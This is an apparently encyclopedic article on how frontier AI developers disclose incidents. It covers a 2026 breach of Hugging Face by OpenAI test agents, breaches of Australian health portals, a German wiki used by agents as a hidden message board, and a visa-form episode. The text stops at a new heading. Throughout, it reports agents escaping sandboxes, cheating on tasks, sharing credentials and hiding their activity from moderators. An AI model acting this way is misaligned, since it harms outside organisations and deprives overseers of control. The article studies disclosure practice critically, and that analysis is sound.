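# Incident reporting by frontier AI developers: disclosure, revision and standard taxonomies

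## What an AI incident is and who can be told about it

Incident reporting by AI developers means telling others when an AI system has caused harm or could have done so. An incident here is an event in which someone attacked or misused an AI system, or in which the system acted outside its instructions. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because most of the evidence about an incident is on their own computers, they decide much of what victims, governments and the public learn about it, and when.

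A breach in July 2026 shows why those decisions can matter. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know who was behind the attack. It had reported the breach to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) stated that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from an internal test and gone looking for the test's answers. Until then, anyone reading Hugging Face's account would have taken the breach for a criminal attack and misjudged where the danger came from.

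An AI agent is a model with tools that let it take actions on computers, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. A cybersecurity evaluation tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Developers run these tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. For that reason, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July test ran with weaker safeguards than the company's public products. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what code an agent can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a computer system who is asking and what they may do, so anyone with a copy can act in the owner's name.

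The models being tested may be unknown to the public and run with fewer restraints than any released model. If the sandbox fails, people who have never heard of the test can find an agent in their systems.

### Target, tool and source

The AI in an incident may be the target of an attack, a tool that someone misuses, or an agent that causes the problem by acting without instruction. Incident responders already divide incidents in a similar way. For example, Gerard Johansen's webcast for Antisyphon Training covered attackers' use of AI, attacks on AI and "internally generated" incidents.

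When the AI is the target, a thief may want the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the data that users have entrusted to the service. In October 2026 OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had leaked. The company said 1.4% of users were affected. Some of them reported unauthorised charges, in the worst case $1,700 in one night. These details are third-hand, from Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by a security company.

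Misuse is different because the model is carrying out a person's orders. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a very similar example of malicious use, in which a state actor runs offensive cyber operations through several accounts with one AI provider.

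*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the clearest example of AI as the source of an incident. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, although no one had attacked the model or told it to use the live site. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

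US agencies now call an event of this type an "SI control incident". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. Hoefer notes that an event counts as a control incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. This matters for disclosure because there may be no outside witness when an agent breaks its limits inside the developer's own network, whereas a company whose servers an agent has entered may notice and speak up, as Hugging Face did.

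The categories overlap. For OpenAI, the July breach was a case of AI as the source, while for Hugging Face it was an ordinary intrusion with its own servers as the target. On 16 July Hugging Face still thought the breach was misuse. It described an attacker and wondered whether that attacker was running a hosted model with its restrictions broken or an openly downloadable one. Only OpenAI had the records that could answer the question. An expert at BeyondTrust, the security company behind the article that Lebanon 24 summarised, makes a related objection to the official definition, which excludes agents that an adversary has hijacked. He argues that at the moment of an incident the agent's intention is usually unknown, and the investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. The objection seems right for the first hours or days, when a report can describe what happened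 and leave the kind of incident open.

A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so. Hoefer argues for recording near misses because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. OpenAI had such signs before July. Drawing on the company's technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw an agent gain internet access in late May that it should not have had, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what the May event meant. On a strict reading, that event could be called an incident in its own right, since the agent had already crossed a limit.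 Because the distinction between near misses and incidents is not sharp, a developer that reports only incidents has some freedom to decide which events count.

### Affected parties, authorities and the public

Three kinds of communication can follow an incident. Notification goes to the person or organisation whose systems or data the incident reached. A regulatory report goes to a public authority, whether the law requires it or the developer volunteers it, and may stay confidential. Public disclosure is a statement that anyone can read. Usage varies, and NIST's general cybersecurity guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), includes regulators among the recipients of "notification", along with customers and partners. Separating notification from regulatory reporting is more useful here because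 regulators and victims do quite different things with what they learn.

An affected third party, meaning an organisation or user outside the developer, needs information so that it can cancel stolen credentials, search its own logs, rebuild whatever the intruder changed and perhaps warn its own customers. Getting this information quickly matters more than getting all of it. In the OpenCode case, only the account holder could cancel a leaked key, through the provider that had issued it, and an account holder who had not been told would have no reason to try. In voluntary guidance published in October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies asked developers to notify parties whose systems an agent exploited, even if they were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

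Such bystanders are common. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, all disclosed by four frontier developers between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents had reached an outside party. He sells protection to such parties, so he has an interest in the number, but his list includes an Australian Medicare portal and the State Department's forms, whose operators were not testing advanced AI agents.

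Authorities need incident reports for oversight. By comparing reports from several developers, officials can find out which controls fail repeatedly, and can tell a new class of failure from one that ordinary security practice already handles. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes this reporting as one-way, from company to authority, after the event and within a set period. The Forum, an industry body, distinguishes such reports from the continuing exchange of safety findings among developers, researchers and governments. It also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, a position one would also expect from companies that would have to meet them. The threshold for mandatory reporting depends on the jurisdiction. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting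 Regimes*, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, while Californian officials said the breach fell short of the state's threshold.

Public disclosure has the most varied readership. Users want to know whether to change a password. According to Hoefer, test designers learn which behaviour to test for, insurers learn which controls reduce risk, and courts get a basis for deciding whether a failure was foreseeable. Rival developers read these statements too. The EU's rules do not require a developer to share its lessons routinely across the industry, as GovAI points out, so a public post-mortem may be the only version its competitors ever see. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the October guidance as asking for public sharing, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

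A single text can serve all of these readers. In its 16 July announcement, Hugging Face mentioned its report to law enforcement, promised to contact affected parties directly and gave every user practical advice. More often, companies give different readers different versions, sometimes for good reason. Details of an unrepaired software flaw help the company that has to fix it but also help the next attacker, so OpenAI informed the software's maker before naming the product publicly. A more self-interested reason is legal exposure. A candid record of what engineers knew and when can prevent the next incident, but Hoefer observes that it could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A thin public statement therefore does not prove that the victims or a regulator were told equally little, but it does leave outsiders unable to check.

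### Eight questions for a complete account

A complete account of an incident answers the eight questions below. The list is this reference's own, and no law or standard prescribes it in this form. It overlaps with what Nelson and colleagues expect an investigation to establish, such as the sequence of events, the systems involved, the root cause and the extent of the damage.

1. What did the system do? The answer should describe actions. "A security incident" could mean a model that sent an unauthorised message or one that took control of a server.

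2. When did it happen? The beginning is often earlier than it first appears. The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI traced the unauthorised communication behind the attack to a training run on 12 May.

3. Which model was it, and with which safeguards? The behaviour of a research model with its filters off is weak evidence about the product that people use. The same behaviour in a released model with every safeguard running would be a much graver finding.

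4. Whose systems did it reach? This includes services that an agent used along the way. By its count of 28 July, OpenAI had found four accounts on four other services that its models had entered as part of the Hugging Face incident.

5. What data or control did it gain? Reading a file, copying it and altering it are different harms, and the power to run commands on a server may be worse than any of them. Hugging Face reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. How much comfort "no evidence" gives depends on how good the logs are.

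6. Who detected it, and when? The answer is a test of the developer's monitoring. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, whereas OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI learned that it was responsible, writes Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that this had already happened.

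7. Why did it happen? Causes can lie in a model's training, in the set-up of a test or in plain human error. OpenAI pointed to habits such as cheating on tasks and refusing to give up on ones that seemed impossible. Anthropic, by TechRadar's account, mainly blamed operational failures in its own cases: a misunderstanding with a partner had left test machines on the live internet. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, warns that outward behaviour often leaves the underlying cause uncertain, so a good answer comes with a degree of confidence attached.

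8. What has changed since? A plan is worth less than a repair that someone has tested. One method in the October guidance, as National Law Review summarises it, is to replay the incident and see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it.

No first statement can answer all eight, and developers sometimes have legitimate reasons for leaving details out. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI did not say in its 21 July announcement what data its models had accessed, how long they had had access before detection, or which software was at fault. At the time, the investigation was still under way and the software's maker was still working on a fix.

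Many accounts are incomplete, though. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. According to the company's figures in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version and 24% fully explained the root cause. The ledger covers only publicly reported incidents, so the proportions are presumably lower for all incidents.

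## How incidents are discovered and how long disclosure takes

An incident usually becomes public in five steps: the event occurs, someone detects it, someone attributes it to a particular developer's model, the developer notifies the affected third party, and someone publishes an account. The order can vary. Hugging Face published before anyone had traced its intruder to OpenAI, and in other cases the press published before the developer did. Timing each step separately helps because a three-month delay can come from poor monitoring or from an email sent to the wrong address, and these problems need different fixes.

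Even the start of an incident can be hard to date, because agents may act over many runs and several weeks. An investigator has to choose between the first breach of a limit and the first contact with an outside system. For the Hugging Face breach, the start could be either 12 May or 11 July, depending on that choice. A developer that counts from the later date will report a shorter delay.

Detection is slow partly because there are so many records to review. The review in which OpenAI found its breach of an Australian health portal covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that by October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. That is too much for staff to read, so OpenAI's models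 help, and anything they miss may never be found. The affected organisation can have trouble detecting a breach for a different reason, which is that an agent that comes in through a public web page can look like any other visitor.

The victim of an incident and the developer have different evidence about who was involved. A site's operator sees account names and network addresses, which often lead only to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers. The developer has the transcript of what its agent did. A developer that finds the incident in its own transcripts knows immediately which model was responsible, but may still have to work out who runs the affected system.

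After an incident is discovered, the developer may delay notification while it establishes more facts, consults its lawyers or looks for the right recipient. Publication may also be delayed until the software is fixed, or because one of the parties, possibly the victim, would rather keep the incident quiet.

The table lists the steps for incidents disclosed in 2026. "Unknown" means that no account cited in this section gives a date. Each lag is the difference between two dates, given as a range where only the month is public.

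| Incident | Event | Detection | Attribution to a model | Notification | Publication | Lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July; OpenAI: 19 July | 19–21 July | 19–21 July, when Hugging Face already knew of the breach | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July | Event to OpenAI's detection: 8 days; event to OpenAI's statement: 10 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Event to detection: up to 55 days; detection to notification: at least 29; event to notification: 84; event to publication: 98 |
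| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | From May | Site moderator: June; researchers: late August; OpenAI: unknown, weeks before 4 September | Researchers: by 4 September; OpenAI: unknown | Unknown | Reuters: 4 September; OpenAI: 5 September | Event to publication: 96–126 days |
| Wikimedia services (Wikimedia blames OpenAI's agents) | Unknown | Unknown | By 5 October | Unknown | 5 October | Unknown |
| Later New South Wales case (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | Up to 2 days to notification |
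| Three companies (Anthropic) | Unknown | July | July | Unknown | July | Unknown |
| Fourth evaluation incident (Anthropic) | January | August | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Event to publication: 221–251 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | Unknown | 72 days after the event | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Event to detection: 72 days |
| Gemini (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 6 October | Unknown |
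| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 11 August | Unknown |

Anthropic's fourth incident has the longest measurable lag, and the Hugging Face breach has the shortest complete one. Anthropic missed a set of test sessions in its July review and identified them in August, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The difference in lag partly reflects how people found the incidents. Victims that notice an intruder at all tend to notice soon, while a search through old logs can only find old events. The table therefore doesn't show that victims are generally quick to notice intruders.

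### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and publishes statistics about it through an online portal. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. According to the company's explanation, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it gained non-public access to the portal and continued searching there, through technical information and source code. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

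Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach when it happened. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI checked earlier training and testing for other affected organisations, and its security team had documented the Australian breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual count of 84 days, which appears to combine the American date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days when both dates use the same country's calendar.

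OpenAI may have missed a chance to disclose the breach sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to Guardian Australia reporting cited by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. That account does not establish whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

OpenAI eventually emailed the Australian government at an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, later said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it received hoaxes. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* quotes the email's opening, which described "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". The email went on to say that a model had used the flaw, but someone skimming it could have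 mistaken it for a helpful tip rather than an admission of intrusion.

Services Australia treated the email much like a tip. Its staff opened it on the afternoon of 11 September and began checking the flaw after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline at 6pm. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. Of the 43 days from 12 August to the public announcement, 14 came after the email, and sending it to a more suitable address might have shortened that part of the delay.

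In the email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. According to IT-Online, however, OpenAI's public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), said the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The apology also covered three other health and crime statistics services, and the findings varied widely. At one, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents' attempts to bypass access controls had failed and the downloaded material appeared to be public already.

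OpenAI and Services Australia both contributed to the two-week gap between notification and publication. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, its term for models acting in ways their developers did not intend, along with six incident reports. The portal breach did not appear to be among them. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts incidents that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". A ministerial staffer who had read news coverage of the framework noted limits of six and twelve business days for other incidents. The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore seem to have had the loosest deadline. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". His agency was still checking its logs, which was a reasonable ground for a short silence, although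 the portal was already offline.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time. He complained about OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In November his government called the disclosure inadequate, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

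OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Staff had also thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, he said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon accepted that neither reason was good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes his conclusion that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

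OpenAI waited at least 29 days to send a five-paragraph email, and later had to contradict what the email said about credentials. A delay can be justified, since a hasty notice can be wrong and send a security team after the wrong problem, but this one also left the flaw open. At least 34 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and the portal's shutdown, and anyone else who found the same weakness in that time could have used it.

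Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. That would be a large improvement, but it is unclear from KBC's report whether the 48 hours began with the breach or with its discovery.

### The wikis that Reuters reported

OpenAI said nothing publicly about another incident until Reuters reported it. From May 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits and traded ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. A moderator began removing pages in June, and the agents made backup pages, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The moderator therefore noticed the activity within weeks, but nothing in the coverage suggests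 that the moderator knew whose agents they were.

Outside researchers made that connection. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Their evidence was circumstantial. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site afterwards. A prankster could have imitated the usernames, but a prank would not explain the employees' visits as easily.

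In the Reuters story, published on 4 September, sources said that OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks and kept it to themselves while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. According to La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*, four people also told Reuters that people inside the company, including lawyers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it their findings, and said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. This last point may be right, but it does not explain why OpenAI had not published a separate report.

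A day later, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). Such a standard is hard to write, as this case shows. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed. Anyone may edit DseWiki, so agents could misuse it without breaking in, and a reporting rule limited to unauthorised access might miss this episode.

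Reuters found that the agents had also taken over many other sites, which OpenAI had not disclosed either. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its own report. According to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, by the consultant Januschewsky (2026), the foundation reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* describes no successful break-in, but the foundation still had to deal with the effects and find their cause.

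### Google, Meta and a shared testing firm

After a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed an incident in which its Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to several systems. Agence France-Presse, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, describes it as Google's consumer model. If the version involved had the safeguards that ordinary users get, the case would be more worrying than the portal breach, which involved an experimental model. AFP, which gives the incident one sentence, does not say whether it had them, or when the incident happened or was discovered.

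Meta also made a statement about an incident of its own. The known link to the other developers' cases is Irregular, a contractor that tests the security of AI models. By 11 August, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported that incidents at all three companies involved Irregular. This does not prove that Irregular was at fault. Anthropic, for instance, described its own cases as the result of a misunderstanding with a partner, which could mean that both sides made mistakes.

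When a developer outsources a test, the contractor may know how the test machines connect to the internet, while the developer knows what its model did. Either can miss a breach that would be obvious to someone with both sets of records. But a contractor that learns of a faulty set-up at one client can check the others, so incidents at several developers may be discovered together. Three disclosures that involve one testing firm are therefore weaker evidence of a widespread problem than three that arose separately.

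### Who found the incidents

Developers found the Medicare breach and Anthropic's four evaluation incidents by reviewing old records, and both companies began those reviews after the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face is the clearest case of a victim finding an incident, and Wikimedia is another. Many of the incidents in the table were therefore discovered because one victim, Hugging Face, had good monitoring. If it had missed its intruder, OpenAI might have had no reason to look at what its models had been doing in June.

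The German-language wiki case is harder to classify. A moderator saw the edits first, OpenAI knew of them before the press did, and outside researchers and a news agency made them public. The Journal made Google's case public, but it is not known who first discovered that case or Meta's.

No government evaluator found any of the incidents in the table. These evaluators usually test models that developers give them, so they are poorly placed to notice an unreleased model on someone else's server. In the Medicare case, Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after another part of the Australian government received the email.

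### How many incidents remain unknown

A table like this one includes only incidents that were noticed and then made public, so it cannot show what share of all incidents it contains. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI sent that email only because of a review prompted by trouble at another company.

The way incidents are discovered also skews the sample. Outside researchers can find an agent's edits to a public wiki, which remain there for anyone to read, but not its reading of a file on a private server. Developers can search for such cases, but the design of a search limits what it finds. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test sessions and still missed the set that contained the January incident. That is a reason to treat with some caution the company's assurance to the Australian hearing that it had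 searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to government systems there. The assurance still carries some weight because the search was large and Anthropic was addressing a parliament.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Mitiga's co-founder counted roughly 30 public accounts from four developers, and in about half of them the incident had reached an outside party. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one account can cover several organisations, but many of the organisations OpenAI notified probably do not appear in any public account. OpenAI's review, which goes back to November 2025, may add more.

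The overlap between two searches for incidents cannot give a reliable estimate of how many incidents there are in total. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, by marking and releasing the animals from one catch and counting how many reappear in a second. If two independent searches found 40 and 30 incidents, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 ÷ 10, or 120. But developers do not publish their full lists, so outsiders cannot count the overlap. The searches are also unlikely to be independent, since a conspicuous incident is easier for everyone to find, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

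Recent incidents are missing from the public record simply because not enough time has passed for them to be disclosed. An event on 1 October 2026 with the same 98-day lag as the Medicare breach would become public on 7 January 2027. Until then, few reported incidents that autumn could mean either that the agents had behaved well or that nobody had yet reported what they did.

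## How OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach changed

Between 16 July and 26 August 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI gave six public accounts of the same breach. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said it was responsible on 21 July. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added dated updates to the top of its own post on 28 and 29 July. On 5 August, two OpenAI employees gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The later accounts mostly fill gaps in the earlier ones, but OpenAI already had some of the missing facts.

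The table grades each account against the eight questions a complete account should answer. Each column covers everything the company had said by that date, so an update is graded together with the post it amends. "Yes" means the account settles the question or, for Hugging Face, settles it for the company's own systems. "Partly" means something important is missing. The grades involve judgement, and another reader might change a few.

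| Question | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | Hugging Face, 27 July | OpenAI, 28–29 July | OpenAI at Black Hat, 5 August | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Partly: outline | Partly: outline | Yes | Partly: names the flawed software | Partly: adds the agents' message board | Yes |
| When did it happen? | Partly: "over a weekend" | No | Yes: 9–13 July | No | Partly: main dates from 7 May | Yes: dated events from 20 April |
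| Which model, with which safeguards? | No: model unknown | Partly: one model named | Partly: traced to an OpenAI test | Partly: second model a research prototype | Partly | Yes: two models and their roles |
| Whose systems did it reach? | Partly: its own | Partly: OpenAI's and Hugging Face's | Partly: adds an outside launchpad | Partly: adds four accounts, services unnamed | Partly | Partly: one service still unnamed |
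| What data or control did it gain? | Partly: effect on customers open | Partly | Yes | Partly: adds use of the four accounts | Partly: adds control of OpenAI's own machines | Yes |
| Who detected it, and when? | Partly: its own team, "earlier this week" | Partly: "internally", no date | Partly: access cut on 13 July | Partly | Partly: adds 19 and 20 July | Yes: adds the alert of 27 June |
| Why did it happen? | Partly: its own software flaws | Partly: cheating on a test | Partly | Partly | Partly: adds impossible tasks | Partly: adds training, omits the prompt |
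| What has changed since? | Partly: repairs listed | Partly: measures begun | Partly | Partly: prototype withdrawn | Partly | Partly: much still in development |

On this grading, OpenAI had fully answered none of the eight questions before its final report, in which it answered five. Hugging Face had answered three within two weeks of cutting off the intruder. Its timeline gives times to the minute and names each route of attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face could answer sooner partly because, as the victim, it had less to fear from candour, and partly because it had fewer records to search.

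A company may revise its account because it has learned something new, because it left out a fact it already had, or because its wording gave readers the wrong idea. Better monitoring would help only in the first case. OpenAI's final report is the best evidence of which reason applies, because it dates what staff noticed and did. But OpenAI wrote the report itself, and an engineer on call in June may have known things that the people drafting a public statement in July did not.

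### Facts the companies had not yet established

In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had not identified the model behind the attack and was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Eleven days later it could say that the agent came from an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, and had opened five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to such tests. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the passage. The record contains no evidence that Hugging Face knew either fact on 16 July.

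The number five covers only the customer content, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face also reported that the agents had reached an internal database, several production clusters, some source code and a store of 136 keys. Its first disclosure had mentioned "a limited set of internal datasets" and "several credentials", which was reasonable for the first days of an investigation but understated how far the agents had got.

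OpenAI also did not know at first that it was the intruder. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, which it is unlikely to have done if it had known. According to the technical report, OpenAI received an alert on 19 July about odd behaviour inside its network but had no reason at the time to connect it with Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials. Hugging Face also recognised, from its own investigation, the address of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI published its first post on 21 July.

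OpenAI took longer to settle the number of models involved. Its first post blamed "a combination of OpenAI models" and described two of them. Its president, Greg Brockman, then hinted that there were more. "We mentioned two of them," he told Fortune's Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The final report limits the intrusion to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and attributes most of the activity to the research model. OpenAI's summary post on the same day refers to tests of "several" models, which is consistent with the report if some of the tested models took no part. OpenAI probably did not have a firm answer on 21 July, because working out which of several hundred agents ran on which model takes time, though it would have known from the start which models it was testing.

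The reported start of the incident moved earlier as the investigation went on. Hugging Face's first disclosure described movement through its network over a weekend. Hugging Face's timeline starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The Black Hat speakers began with a training run of 7 May. The earliest event in OpenAI's final report is from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to Artifactory, an internal software package server that agents later used to exchange messages. OpenAI calls this the earliest "confirmed" activity of its kind, which suggests that someone found it by searching old logs. A statement written a day after OpenAI learned of its own involvement could hardly have included it.

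The clean-up in late July was also less complete than OpenAI's wording implied. OpenAI said in its 28 July update that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. According to the final report, staff found and shut down another saved version from the same model family on 29 July. The update may have been accurate about the one model it mentioned, and OpenAI seems to have learned of the other version only the next day. But OpenAI did not mention that version in the second update it published on 29 July.

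### Facts that OpenAI had and left out

OpenAI had good reason not to name the flawed software, Artifactory, on 21 July, because its maker was still working on a fix. OpenAI named the product a week later, and Forlini identified the maker as JFrog. Hugging Face had also withheld names on 16 July, when it complained that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack, though it obviously knew whose models they were. According to Forlini, the July timeline identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face had said it was sharing its feedback with the providers, which may explain the delay.

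OpenAI's omission of the dates of its own discovery is harder to excuse, because establishing them needed no forensic work and publishing them would not have helped an attacker. Staff had received the alert two days before OpenAI published its first post, and had made the connection to Hugging Face one day before. OpenAI gave neither date in the post or in the updates. On 29 July, Forlini still listed when OpenAI realised it was responsible among the unknowns. The speakers at Black Hat disclosed it on 5 August.

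A more important omission was that the agents had been leaving messages for each other on Artifactory, where they shared credentials and techniques. In the first post and its updates, OpenAI described models that had found a way onto the internet and then into Hugging Face, but did not mention the messages. OpenAI's responders knew about them. On 20 July, the day before the first post, they disabled 311 parts of the server that agents had used as a message board, according to the final report. The public learned of the message board from the Black Hat talk, 15 days after the post.

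That fact changes how a reader understands the incident, because a security team would watch for different signs from several hundred agents that share what they learn than from one persistent model. OpenAI may have wanted to understand the behaviour before describing it, and it had called its findings "preliminary". But on 21 July it could accurately have said, in one sentence, that the agents had communicated and that it was still studying how.

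OpenAI's first post mentioned only Hugging Face as an outside victim. A week later the company added four accounts on four other services. The agents had used one as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI presented these as finds from a continuing review, and some of them probably were, but it already knew of at least one when it published the first post. The credentials that led OpenAI to Hugging Face on 20 July came from files in an outside account, and the company was already arranging to preserve and remove the material there. Publicity before that work was finished might have led other people to the files. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the service's name for a few days, but a weaker one for not saying that another service was involved.

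The final report also describes an episode missing from the earlier accounts. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed on the internet while doing unrelated research. They used tokens of this kind to create a repository and a small relay program on the platform through other people's accounts. OpenAI writes that it has no evidence of a link between this activity and the July intrusion. It does not say when investigators found the May activity, so readers cannot tell whether the company could have disclosed it sooner.

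### The warnings before July

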